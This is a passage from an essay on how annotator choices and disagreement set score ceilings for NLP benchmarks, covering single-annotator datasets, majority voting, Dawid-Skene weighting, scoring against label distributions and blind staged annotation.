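The system matched the annotator's final phrases better than the annotator's own first pass did, and the gap is wider within shared sentences, meaning those marked in both versions being compared. Phrases can match only in these sentences. If phrases are spread evenly over sentences, dividing the phrase F1 by the sentence F1 gives a rough phrase score for the shared sentences alone. This is 62% for the annotator's first pass (41.84/67.44, pooled figures) and 81% for the system (46.41/57.27). The system's score is close to the 78.6 that the organisers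 measured when they supplied the gold sentences. The system probably did better because it could learn the new way of cutting phrases from 287 articles.

A system that starts from plain text can't be expected to reach 61.29 on triples, because the gold phrases already contain many of the annotator's decisions, such as which words matter and where a phrase ends. But the score does show that the annotator put phrases together in a fairly regular way, which a system can learn well enough to score far above 22%. Most of the end-to-end loss arises earlier, when the system picks different sentences and phrases from the annotator's.

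### What the organisers put down to subjectivity

D'Souza and colleagues call 61.29 a strong result given the subjective decisions that "may have crept into the data" and caused considerable variation in the annotator's labelling. They also list as a limitation that one person made all the labels and that the only agreement figure is that person's agreement with themselves. For later versions, they recommend blind labelling in several stages by several annotators.

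They don't blame the low end-to-end scores entirely on subjectivity. Fewer than 10% of the sentences in an article are contribution sentences, which makes them hard to pick out, and some teams blamed this imbalance for their results. The training articles were also spread unevenly across topics. One topic had 101 articles, seven had only one, and more than half had fewer than five.

D'Souza and Auer defend using one annotator on the grounds that one person's decisions are uniform within a pass. They add that another annotator might have produced a different scheme without either person being wrong. This uniformity is a good reason to expect systems to learn the labels, but because it is specific to one person, a good score may not carry over to someone else's labels.

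### Signs that systems learned the annotator

The title rule is the clearest example. A program that marks every title as a contribution sentence, and nothing else, has a precision of 90% on the test set. Under the rule from the annotator's first pass, its precision would have been 0%. The difference comes entirely from a decision that one person made while labelling the trial articles for the second time.

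The title rule also raises the scores of real systems. The best system of 2021 marked about 20 sentences per test article, compared with about 17 in the gold standard. If it found nearly all the titles, its sentence F1 would have been about 54 without the rule, instead of 57.27.

Liu and colleagues' system also did well because its sentence classifier used the nearest section headings and the sentence's position in the article. D'Souza and colleagues found these features more reliable than correcting for the imbalance, and explain that the annotator had marked sentences from only a few sections, usually close to the section heading. Part of this pattern comes from the articles themselves, since authors tend to put important statements there. But part of it arises because the annotator was told to look in certain places, and a second annotator who read every section with equal attention would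 probably have marked a wider spread of sentences.

Later work on the same data improved most on sentence selection. In *A BERT-based sequential deep neural architecture to identify contribution statements*, Gupta, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on its main task and two extra ones, naming the section a sentence comes from and recognising sentences with citations. In the first four rows, the stages are scored separately, and each receives the gold labels of the stage before it.

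| | Best system in 2021 | Gupta and colleagues, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 57.27 | 64.21 |
| Phrases | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| Headings | 82.5 | 84.5 |
| Triples | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Average of all four, from plain text | 49.72 | 57.54 |

The last row shows a system scoring nearly eight points higher on the same gold standard three years later, so systems in 2021 had not reached the limit of what this annotator's labels allow. The sentence score, one of the four parts, rose by 6.9 points, so the other three must have risen by about 8 points each on average.

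Scores for phrases and triples hardly changed when systems were given the gold labels from the previous stage. The remaining errors may come from unpredictable variation in the annotator's labels. However, both systems build on BERT, a language model from 2018, and were trained on the same few hundred articles, so their scores could also have levelled off at a similar point for technical reasons.

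Gupta and colleagues raised F1 on headings from 82.0 to 84.5 by using a pattern in the annotator's labels. The annotator never gave one training article both the heading "experimental setup" and the heading "hyperparameters" (the settings of a model), so the researchers merged the two headings and had a separate classifier choose between them after reading the whole paragraph. This pattern follows a written rule, since the annotation scheme reserves "experimental setup" for articles that describe their hardware. A system should get credit for learning a written rule, but it's less clear that it should get credit for learning an annotator's unwritten habit. With only one annotator, the scores don't show which of the two a system has learned.

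### Accepting answers that the annotator didn't think of

Judging a system's output directly, instead of matching it against a fixed list, is one way to reduce the influence of one annotator's habits. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) describes a similar task in which a language model extracts contributions from a different set of papers. An annotator listed each paper's contributions by hand, then aligned the model's list with this reference. A contribution from the model could match a reference contribution directly, cover part of one, or combine several. If it matched nothing, the annotator checked it against the written requirements and could accept it as an additional valid contribution. NLPContributionGraph's scoring would have counted most of these splits, combinations and additions as errors.

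The researchers report high precision and recall, but an annotator who judges a contribution after seeing it is likely to give the model the benefit of the doubt. Resnik and Lin observed the same tendency in people who review a colleague's labels. The researchers also paid an outside NLP expert to repeat the check on 25 papers, which is better than relying on one person. However, the expert chose the papers, so they may not be typical.

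### Checking one person's labels: BenchIE-FL

Open information extraction turns a sentence into short statements of fact, each with a relation between two arguments. A system given "The group was created in 2020 by three people" should extract that the group was created in 2020 and, separately, that three people created it. The BenchIE benchmark tries to list every acceptable wording of each fact, so that a system scored by exact match doesn't lose points for its phrasing.

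Lamarche and Langlais (2024), in *BenchIEFL*, examined 50 of its 300 sentences. The gold standard lacked at least one fact for 26 of them and contained at least one false fact for 15. In 26 sentences, exact match rejected a valid fact that at least one system had extracted, despite the gold standard's lists of accepted wordings.

Lamarche then relabeled all 300 sentences under new guidelines. The new version, BenchIE-FL, has 1,798 facts, up from 1,354, mainly because the new guidelines require splitting facts as finely as possible and including facts that the sentence clearly implies.

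Because one person had made all the new labels, the researchers asked two colleagues, each with more than 20 years of experience, to check a sample of 50 sentences. Half had the old labels and half had the new, and the checkers didn't know which were which. They marked labels that left out facts, labels that should have been split, and relations that didn't make sense on their own. For nearly every type of error, they found more than twice as many in the old labels as in the new. The kappa between the two checkers ranged from 0.62 to 0.68.

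The check is useful evidence that Lamarche's labels contain few careless mistakes. It is weaker evidence about Lamarche's annotation habits, because the checkers judged whether the labels followed the new guidelines, and the old labels had followed different ones. The checkers also didn't write their own labels, so we can't tell from the check how many of the 1,798 facts another annotator would have chosen. Lamarche and Langlais concluded that checking labels is too demanding for people who haven't fully absorbed the guidelines.

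The BenchIE-FL paper favors testing whether a benchmark predicts how useful systems are. It used the output of seven systems for two kinds of question answering and for filling a database with facts, then correlated the results with the systems' benchmark scores. The correlations were 0.94, 0.50 and 0.94 for BenchIE-FL, against 0.62, 0.31 and 0.63 for the original BenchIE.

This test addresses the single-annotator problem more directly than the blind check, since any of the annotator's habits unrelated to usefulness would weaken the correlation. But it covers only seven systems for the first task and six for the others. On the database task, one system scored 0.396 against 0.149 for the next best, and a single outlier like that can produce a high correlation. For the first task, the researchers used their own matching rules to decide which answers were right, which may have favoured their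 benchmark. The test is promising, but with so few systems it can't show that one annotator is enough.

### Seven annotators and the systems they trained

An older experiment, Ngai and Yarowsky's *Rule Writing or Annotation*, shows how much depends on who the annotator is. Seven computer science students with no training in linguistics marked simple noun phrases in newspaper text. The gold standard was the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences with expert grammatical labels. The students practised on up to 50 sentences, seeing the Treebank's answer after each one, and felt ready after about 15 minutes.

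Each student then labelled 500 sentences in ten rounds. In each round, the computer picked sentences on which several versions of a model disagreed, since training on those improves a system most. Finally, each student labelled 100 test sentences in a row, of the same kind the systems labelled. Their F1 scores against the Treebank were 92.92, 92.54, 91.27, 90.20, 88.17, 86.14 and 83.86.

F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as the gold standard. The Treebank's expert labels would therefore have scored 83.86 if the last student's labels had been the gold standard for those 100 sentences, and 92.92 if the first student's had been. The choice of annotator would have changed the score by nine points, on a task much more clear-cut than picking out a paper's contributions.

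Ngai and Yarowsky also trained a system on each student's labels and tested it against the Treebank. Each system scored close to the student whose labels it was trained on, and Ngai and Yarowsky describe the student's score as an effective upper bound on the system's.

A system can score higher against the Treebank than the student whose labels it learned from. Suppose a student's labels differ from the Treebank on 10 noun phrases out of 100, 6 times because of a habit and 4 because of slips. A system with enough examples learns the habit, because it recurs, but not the slips, which are scattered and mostly cancel out. It could then get 94 right while the student gets 90. The systems in the experiment probably had too little data for this. They trained on the student's 500 sentences plus 100 from the Treebank, and the same type of system reached only 92.0 in its original, published test.

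The experiment also doesn't measure how much a system benefits when the same annotator labels its training and test data, because the gold standard was always the Treebank. Measuring that would mean testing each system against new labels from the student who annotated its training data and from the other six students. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* reports a comparison of this kind, but its annotators also wrote the items they labelled.

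### How common single labelling is

Dataset builders often leave out the information readers need to tell whether a single annotator made the gold standard. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had written or labelled the data, and 52% of these papers reported any agreement figure. For 46% of the datasets with labels, the paper didn't explain clearly, or at all, how several labels were reduced to one.

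Neither figure is the share of single-annotator datasets, since a team may measure agreement without reporting it. A published agreement figure also doesn't mean that every item has several labels. To save money, some teams have two or more people label a small part of the data and one person label the rest. Of 288 agreement values that Klie and colleagues collected, 91 came from only part of a dataset. Half of those parts had 200 items or fewer, although the researchers recommend about 500 for a reliable estimate. In such datasets, the agreement figure describes how well the annotators agree, while most of the gold labels may still be one person's decisions.

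The situation is probably worse than these numbers indicate, because Klie and colleagues took their papers from leading conferences and a website that lists popular datasets, and they expect such datasets to be better than average. Their sample also leaves out most datasets made for competitions, including those of SemEval, so it is weak evidence about datasets like NLPContributionGraph. Klie labelled all the papers alone, which took more than 100 hours, and rechecked them several times. The researchers recommend using more than one annotator in any follow-up.

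*Who Annotates in NLP*, a newer and larger audit, gives a similar picture. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers usually report how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). They rarely report whether the annotators had any training (18.7%), and only 34.1% make the guidelines available. They also often omit agreement values and adjudication. Missing guidelines matter most when there is only one annotator, because readers can't tell whether a pattern in the labels comes from a rule or from that person's habits.

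The audit found that reporting has improved since 2018, but more slowly after 2022, the year the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist for authors. Papers in which people judge model output report less detail than papers that build datasets. The researchers point out that a team may have followed a practice without reporting it. They also found their papers by searching for terms such as "manual annotation", which probably favours papers that take annotation seriously.

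Even when dataset creators report using a single annotator, that information can get lost in later papers. Gupta and colleagues write that two independent annotators labeled NLPContributionGraph, with a third to settle disagreements, and give a kappa of 0.75 for sentences on 200 articles. Both papers by the dataset's creators describe one annotator and a trial set of 50 articles, and the only agreement they report is between that annotator's two passes.

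## Labels from several annotators

Benchmark makers usually guard against one person's mistakes and habits by having several people label each item. They then have to choose how to score systems against those labels, and the choice affects the highest score a system can reach. They can take a vote, weight the votes by how reliable each annotator seems, accept any answer an annotator gave, or keep all the labels as a distribution.

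### Majority vote

In a majority vote, the label most annotators chose becomes the gold label. Klie and colleagues found that most dataset builders who reduce several labels to one use a majority vote, although some have an expert decide.

Suppose an item splits annotators 80/20 and three of them vote. The more popular label wins if two or three of them choose it, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. For two labels and an odd number $m$ of voters, the popular label, with share $p$, wins with probability

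$$V_m(p) = \sum_{k > m/2} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

A system's best answer is still the popular label, so $V_m(p)$ replaces $p$ in the ceiling. For the 70/20/10 collection this gives:

| Voters per item | 80/20 item | 50/50 item | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.500 | 0.946 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.950 |

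Adding annotators doesn't help with the 50/50 items, because a vote between two equally popular labels is random. These items make up a tenth of the collection, so they keep the highest expected score at least five points below 100%. Items close to an even split improve very slowly as annotators are added. If 55% of people prefer one label, a majority of five annotators will choose it 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it only about 84% of the time.

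Voting works much better against slips. If annotators mislabel a clear item 8% of the time, as Nie and colleagues' workers did on their test items, a majority vote of three is right 98.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.5%, provided their slips are independent.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether a second large group of annotators would produce the same majority labels on contested items. They had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each part of their data, and compared the majority labels of the two groups. The labels matched on 94% of the items from SNLI, but on only 86% of those from MNLI, another entailment dataset. Even with 100 people in each group, the gold labels differed for about one contested MNLI item in seven.

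The older gold labels, each set by a vote of five annotators, were much harder to match. The table compares the second group's majority labels with the predictions of RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest models in the 2020 study.

| Gold standard | Second group of 100 (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI items, vote of 5 | 77.5 | 74.9 |
| SNLI items, vote of 100 | 94 | 78.7 |
| MNLI items, vote of 5 | 66 | 67.4 |
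| MNLI items, vote of 100 | 86 | 63.5 |

The model did about as well as a panel of 100 people when both were scored against the votes of five annotators. When they were scored against the larger votes, the gap between them was 15 points on one dataset and 22 on the other. These are the hardest items in both datasets, and each human score is based on only 200 items, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance.

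### Weighting annotators by their reliability

A simple vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. They applied this to patient records, where several doctors may note different answers from the same patient.

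The model assumes that each item has one true category. Category $k$ has prevalence $\pi_k$, the share of items that belong to it. Annotator $j$ gives label $l$ to an item of true category $k$ with probability $\theta_{j,k,l}$, so each annotator has a table of error rates. If annotator $j$ gave the item label $y_j$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each category:

$$P(k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

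Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example in which three annotators label one item. Category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 has a prevalence of 0.8.

| Annotator | Chooses 1 when the truth is 1 | Chooses 1 when the truth is 2 | Label for this item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
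| Third | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

For category 1 the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for category 2 it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although two of the three annotators chose category 1. Those two often choose category 1 by mistake, so their labels together favour it by only about 4 to 1. The third annotator rarely chooses category 2 by mistake, so that single label favours category 2 by 8 to 1. Category 2 is also four times as common as category 1.

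In practice nobody knows the error rates or the prevalences, so the algorithm estimates them together with the labels:

1. Start with a guess at each item's category, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out the prevalences and each annotator's error rates. If 40 items seem to belong to category 1 and an annotator gave 30 of them label 1, that rate is 0.75.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each category for each item.
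4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

An annotator who chooses label 1 for 90% of items regardless of their true category has no influence on the result, because that label is equally likely under both categories. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word senses, with up to 25 crowdworkers labeling each sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one sense, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdworkers' labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels.

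If every item has one true label and the annotators' errors are independent, enough labels bring the gold standard close to the truth and the ceiling close to 1. But errors aren't always independent. Passonneau and Carpenter mention that annotators tended to miss the same hard names in a collection one of them helped build.

The assumption of one true label is a bigger problem on split items. Suppose five equally careful annotators label the 70/20/10 collection, and the two categories are equally common. The model treats every dissenting label as an error and estimates that each annotator is right about 93% of the time. When a 50/50 item splits three to two, two labels on each side cancel out, and the remaining label leads the model to give about 93% probability to an answer that half of all readers reject. A high probability can't show that an item has a single answer, because the model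 assumes that every item does. The ceiling is 0.938, the same as for an ordinary vote of five, because equally reliable annotators get equal weights.

If annotators fall into groups that label differently, the model may also treat the smaller group as unreliable and give its labels less weight on every item. That is reasonable if its members are careless, but not if they read the text differently. Few dataset builders seem to have faced this problem. Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that reported weighting annotators this way, and they note that a plain majority vote often does nearly as well.

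### Accepting any annotator's answer

When annotators disagree, a vote discards some of their labels. Where several answers can be right, a benchmark can instead count a system's answer as correct if at least one annotator gave it. If a share $p$ of annotators would give an item's most popular label, a system that gives that label is marked wrong only if all $m$ annotators chose something else, so the highest expected score on the item is $1-(1-p)^m$.

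Accepting any annotator's label raises the score ceiling faster than voting does, and it helps on 50/50 items too. It also makes it easier for poor answers to be marked correct. The table compares the ideal system on the 70/20/10 collection with one that gives the minority label on every 80/20 item.

| Labels accepted per item | Ideal system | System with the unpopular labels | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
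| 1 | 0.910 | 0.790 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.847 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.885 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.065 |

Annotator mistakes matter more when a benchmark accepts any label an annotator chose than when it uses a majority vote, because one mistake is enough to make a wrong answer acceptable. If five annotators each independently mislabel 8% of the clear items in a two-label task, the benchmark will accept a wrong answer for 34% of those items.

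Grammatical error correction allows far more possible answers. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten people each correct the same 50 student essays. Their poster lists the corrections of one sentence, "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today". One annotator left it unchanged, and the other nine produced eight different versions, among them "plays a vital role", "plays an important role" and "is playing a vital important role". If each of those nine annotators had to match one of the other eight exactly, seven would fail.

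Benchmarks for grammatical error correction score individual corrections rather than whole sentences, using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. When Bryant and Ng tried different combinations of annotators as the gold standard, humans never scored above 75%. They proposed reporting a system's score as a ratio to the human score. The ratio makes a score of 60% easier to interpret, but it can exceed 100% because a system can outscore humans.

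Natural Questions, a benchmark that Google released in 2019, pairs questions with Wikipedia pages. Annotators mark a long answer, such as a paragraph, and a short answer within it. One person annotated each training question, but five people annotated each test question, and a system's answer can match any of the five annotations. Google also collected 25 annotations for each question in a sample and estimated a human upper bound of 87% F1 for long answers and 76% for short ones. Annotators have more room to disagree about where a short answer starts and ends.

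Comparisons between systems and humans need care when there are several references. For the first version of SQuAD, another question-answering benchmark, the human score came from treating one annotator's answer as the prediction and comparing it with the others. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimates human performance. The held-out annotator has one fewer reference to match than a system, which alone lowers the human score.

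The grammar and Natural Questions results come from a period when systems produced answers close to the references. Current language models can phrase a good answer in more ways than any practical number of references can cover. Benchmark makers now often have a person or another language model judge each open-ended answer, as the annotator for *The Scientific Contribution Graph* did by accepting valid contributions missing from the reference list. The ceiling then depends on how consistent and lenient the judge is.

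### Scoring against the whole distribution

For tasks with fixed labels, a benchmark can keep the shares of annotators who chose each label and ask the system to predict them. A simple measure is the Manhattan distance between the human shares $p(y)$ and the predicted shares $q(y)$:

$$D = \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

The Manhattan distance between the predicted and annotator label distributions runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for no overlap. Annotators split 50/50 over whether the parachutist "is falling to safety", so a prediction of 100% yes has a distance of |0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0| = 1. A prediction of 80/20 has a distance of 0.6, and one of 50/50 has a distance of 0.

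Disagreement alone no longer lowers a system's score, so a perfect score is possible in principle. But the human shares come from a limited number of people, so even a system that knew the true shares in the 70/20/10 collection would have an average distance of about 0.09 with five labels per item and about 0.02 with 100. A system that puts all its weight on the most popular label has an average distance of 0.18 in both cases.

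Manhattan distance also gives misleading scores when items have few labels. If annotators would split 80/20 on an item that has only one label, a prediction of 80/20 has an expected distance of 0.64, while putting all the probability on the more popular label gives a better score of 0.40. A benchmark with one label per item therefore can't use this measure to reward models for accurately predicting disagreement.

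Nie and colleagues used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The two groups of 100 people were 0.06 apart on the SNLI items and 0.07 apart on the MNLI items, which is about the lowest distance a system could be expected to reach. The nine models, all from 2018 to 2020, were between 0.22 and 0.24 from the human label shares on SNLI and between 0.31 and 0.32 on MNLI. A baseline that gave all three labels equal shares did better than all nine on MNLI, at 0.30. The models had been trained on single gold labels, not to predict disagreement. Higher accuracy did not always mean a closer match. On MNLI, BERT-base came closer to the human shares than the other models but had the second-lowest accuracy.

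### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Entrants in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements train and test systems on this task. The first, in 2021, mixed language and image datasets and drew few entries. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, and used both a distribution score and ordinary F1. The third, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), dropped F1.

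Fifteen teams submitted predictions for some or all of four datasets. In one task they predicted each item's label distribution, and in the other the label a particular annotator gave. The organisers compared predicted and human distributions using Manhattan distance for yes/no labels and entailment categories. For ratings on a scale they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the human ones.

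One item in the paraphrase dataset shows why it matters that the ratings are ordered. Four annotators rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" ask the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. A system that predicts a rating of 1 for everyone is off by 2, 4, 4 and 3 steps, an average distance of 3.25, and no other single rating does better.

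The baseline in the next table always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Labels | Distribution: best system | Distribution: baseline | Individual's label: best system | Individual's label: baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, 7,036 items | 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages, 18,778 items | yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
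| Paraphrase, 500 items | −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Entailment, 500 items | one or more of three | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The best system overall, Opt-ICL, is a large language model first trained on more than 40 datasets with frequent annotator disagreement. To predict an annotator's label, it used examples of how that annotator had labelled other items. These examples helped a lot, while information about the annotator's age, gender or background made almost no difference. The top three teams all predicted individual labels and then combined them into distributions.

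The margins are smallest on irony, where only one team predicted individuals' labels significantly better than the baseline. Part of the remaining distance is probably unavoidable because the irony items have about five labels each. With five labels, even a perfect prediction has an expected distance of 0.26 on an 80/20 item and 0.375 on a 50/50 item, so the best score of 0.422 may be much closer to the lowest achievable distance than to 0.

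The large margins on paraphrase and entailment need a different caution, because the same four people labelled everything in these datasets and wrote explanations for their labels, which the leading systems used. The results are evidence that explanations help a model predict an annotator's labels, but weaker evidence that systems can predict disagreement from the text alone. Leonardelli and colleagues also acknowledge that every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test whether systems can predict the views of people they have no examples from.

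### What a majority label hides

On the 70/20/10 collection, replacing a single annotator with a vote of many raises the ceiling from 0.91 to 0.95. The ideal system gives the same answers in both cases, and on average 91% of people agree with them. The ceiling rises because the vote removes minority labels from the gold standard.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated the size of this effect in real datasets. To correct for annotators who contradict themselves, they estimate each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often over many attempts without remembering the earlier ones. They then score each answer against every annotator's primary label.

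Let $f$ be the probability that an annotator gives a label other than the primary one. With two labels, two attempts by the same person differ when exactly one of them is off, so the rate of self-contradiction is $r = 2f(1-f)$, and therefore

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

In a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of people called toxic. This implies that the chance $f$ of an annotator giving a label other than their primary one is about 0.176. For a comment with a 60/40 split, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is then (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65. Removing the inconsistency changes the split only from 60/40 to about 65/35, so most of the disagreement on such a comment is between annotators.

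Gordon and colleagues scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. Against a majority-vote gold standard, it would get a perfect score on every task.

| Task | Measure | Against all raw labels | Against estimated primary labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
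| Objects in small images (CIFAR-10H) | accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Word senses, 177 sentences | accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A real classifier for toxic comments, based on a popular design from a public competition, had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. A developer who saw only the first score would think the problem was almost solved.

The imaginary classifier's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could get, but its AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe both as maximums. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would place a comment at 45% above one at 5%, even though both have the same majority label. The highest possible AUC for toxic comments is therefore above 0.734.

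The correction is also approximate. Where a dataset had no repeated labels, the researchers estimated inconsistency from patterns across annotators. On the toxic comments, this method gave an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. The 62.6% credibility figure depends entirely on this method. In a check on comments that some people had labelled at least three times, the correction brought accuracy only 27.4% closer to the value calculated from their actual primary labels.

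Many uses need a single answer. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, so a system that perfectly predicts a 65/35 split still has to choose. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues prefer to score decisions by how many people would accept them rather than score predicted distributions. If the website has a written policy, a majority vote of trained annotators is a sensible way to find out whether a comment breaks it.

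Where there is no policy, someone has to choose whose judgement counts. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes jury learning, a later system by Gordon and others. It still produces a single decision, but moderators select the kinds of annotators whose labels decide it. In a test, the moderators chose more diverse groups than the full set of annotators, and 14% of the decisions about toxicity changed.

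Majority voting can also distort what an accuracy score measures. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know It*, simulated ten annotators from two backgrounds who labelled 1,000 items. He varied the items' difficulty and how often the label depended on an annotator's background. The more often labels depended on background, the less a classifier's accuracy against the majority label reflected the difficulty of the task. When he trained and tested a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and averaged the scores, accuracy reflected difficulty much more closely. He designed the simulation to illustrate his argument, so we can't tell from it how strong the effect is in real data.

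Like Plank, Basile wants dataset builders to publish every individual label. This takes almost no extra work once they have collected the labels, and users can still take a majority vote. If a dataset contains only the result of the vote, researchers can't use any of the other methods or calculate how many people a system's answers would satisfy.

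## Blind annotation in stages

Voting and weighting deal with disagreement after the annotators have finished, but dataset builders can also organise the labelling so that fewer disagreements arise and the remaining ones are easier to interpret. One person produced all the labels in NLPContributionGraph, and D'Souza and colleagues recommended a "blind, multi-stage, and multi-annotator" process for the next version. They thought that several people's views would help with inconsistencies in the labels, but they didn't spell out the stages.

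### From pilot to audit

*SciNLP* (Duan, Zhang et al., 2025) came close to following that recommendation. Its annotators marked tasks, models, datasets and metrics, plus 11 kinds of relation between them, in 60 full-length NLP papers. *SemClinBr* (Oliveira, Peters et al., 2020) used a similar procedure to mark symptoms, drugs and other medical concepts in 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes. Neither project used every stage of the full procedure in the table.

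| Stage | What happens | Effect on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | A few people independently label a small sample | Exposes unclear categories |
| Revision | The team rewrites the annotation scheme and tries it on new texts | Removes unclear categories |
| Blind labelling | At least two people label each item without seeing any other labels | Exposes one person's mistakes and habits |
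| Adjudication | Another person, or a fixed rule, settles the differences | Removes most mistakes that only one annotator made |
| Audit | New people label a sample of the finished gold standard | Finds mistakes that the annotators shared |

None of the stages removes real differences of judgement. Adjudication hides them by choosing one label, unless the dataset builder also publishes the individual labels or drops the item.

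For the pilot, Duan and colleagues had two NLP experts draft guidelines, label 12 papers independently, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. The experts then trained five graduate students, and at least two of the students labelled each of the other 48 papers. Cohen's kappa was between 0.83 and 0.91 for the marked terms and between 0.64 and 0.81 for the relations. These figures are a fair test of the scheme because they come from papers that were not used to write the guidelines.

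A team also has to decide when to stop revising its instructions. Oliveira and colleagues kept relabelling and rewriting until agreement had stayed about the same for three consecutive rounds. This rule is sensible because if better instructions no longer raise agreement, the remaining disagreement probably comes from mistakes or real differences, although it could also come from an unnoticed gap in the scheme.

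Oliveira and colleagues eventually had seven medical students for the main labelling, and paired them at random for each document so that one person's habits couldn't dominate. The labelling tool suggested labels from earlier annotations and a medical terminology database, so the students weren't completely blind. The team also left documents with low agreement out of the gold standard, which raises the score ceiling by removing the texts that people find hardest.

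An audit should also be blind, because people who check an existing label tend to give it the benefit of the doubt. TACRED is a large dataset for relation extraction, the task of deciding how two things in a sentence are related, such as a person and their city of birth. In 2017 its makers checked 300 randomly chosen labels and judged 6.7% of them wrong. When Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowdworkers relabel all 106,264 sentences, 23.9% of the labels changed. Sampling error in the 300-label check explains only about three points of the gap between those two figures. Stoica and colleagues had also redefined some of the relations, which explains more of it, and the checkers' leniency toward existing labels may explain some of the rest.

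### Anchoring on labels that people have already seen

Psychologists call it anchoring when a person's judgement drifts towards a value they have already seen. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this effect in the common practice of having people correct labels produced by a program. They used two tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, annotators label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In dependency parsing, they link each word to the word it depends on and name the relation, such as subject or object.

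Five students with months of experience in this kind of labelling worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned them these roles:

1. One student labelled the sentence from scratch.
2. A different student reviewed those labels and changed any that seemed wrong. The result was the human gold standard.
3. Two more students each reviewed the output of a different program, one called Turbo and the other RBG, which gave two further gold standards.
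4. The last student ranked the competing labels wherever the three gold standards differed.

Nobody who reviewed or ranked labels knew whether they came from a person or a program. The table gives the percentage of words for which each program got both the link and the relation right.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's labels, reviewed by people | 82.29 | 82.05 |
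| Turbo's output, reviewed by people | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, reviewed by people | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two programs scored equally on the human-written labels. Each scored about four points higher than the other on a gold standard made from its own output. Each also scored two to three points higher on labels that started as the other's output than on the human-written labels, because the two programs make many of the same choices.

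A higher score could also mean that the programs had helped people avoid mistakes, so the judges' ranking matters. The judges preferred the human gold standard in 57% to 64% of the cases where it differed from one made by correcting a program. When a reviewer had accepted a label that only one program proposed, the judges preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time. When both programs had proposed the label, they preferred the human one only 52% to 58% of the time. So the advantage a program gets from its own output comes largely from worse labels that reviewers accepted, but the smaller advantage from labels that both programs share may be mostly deserved. Berzak and colleagues suggest having people review the labels on which several programs agree and write the rest from scratch.

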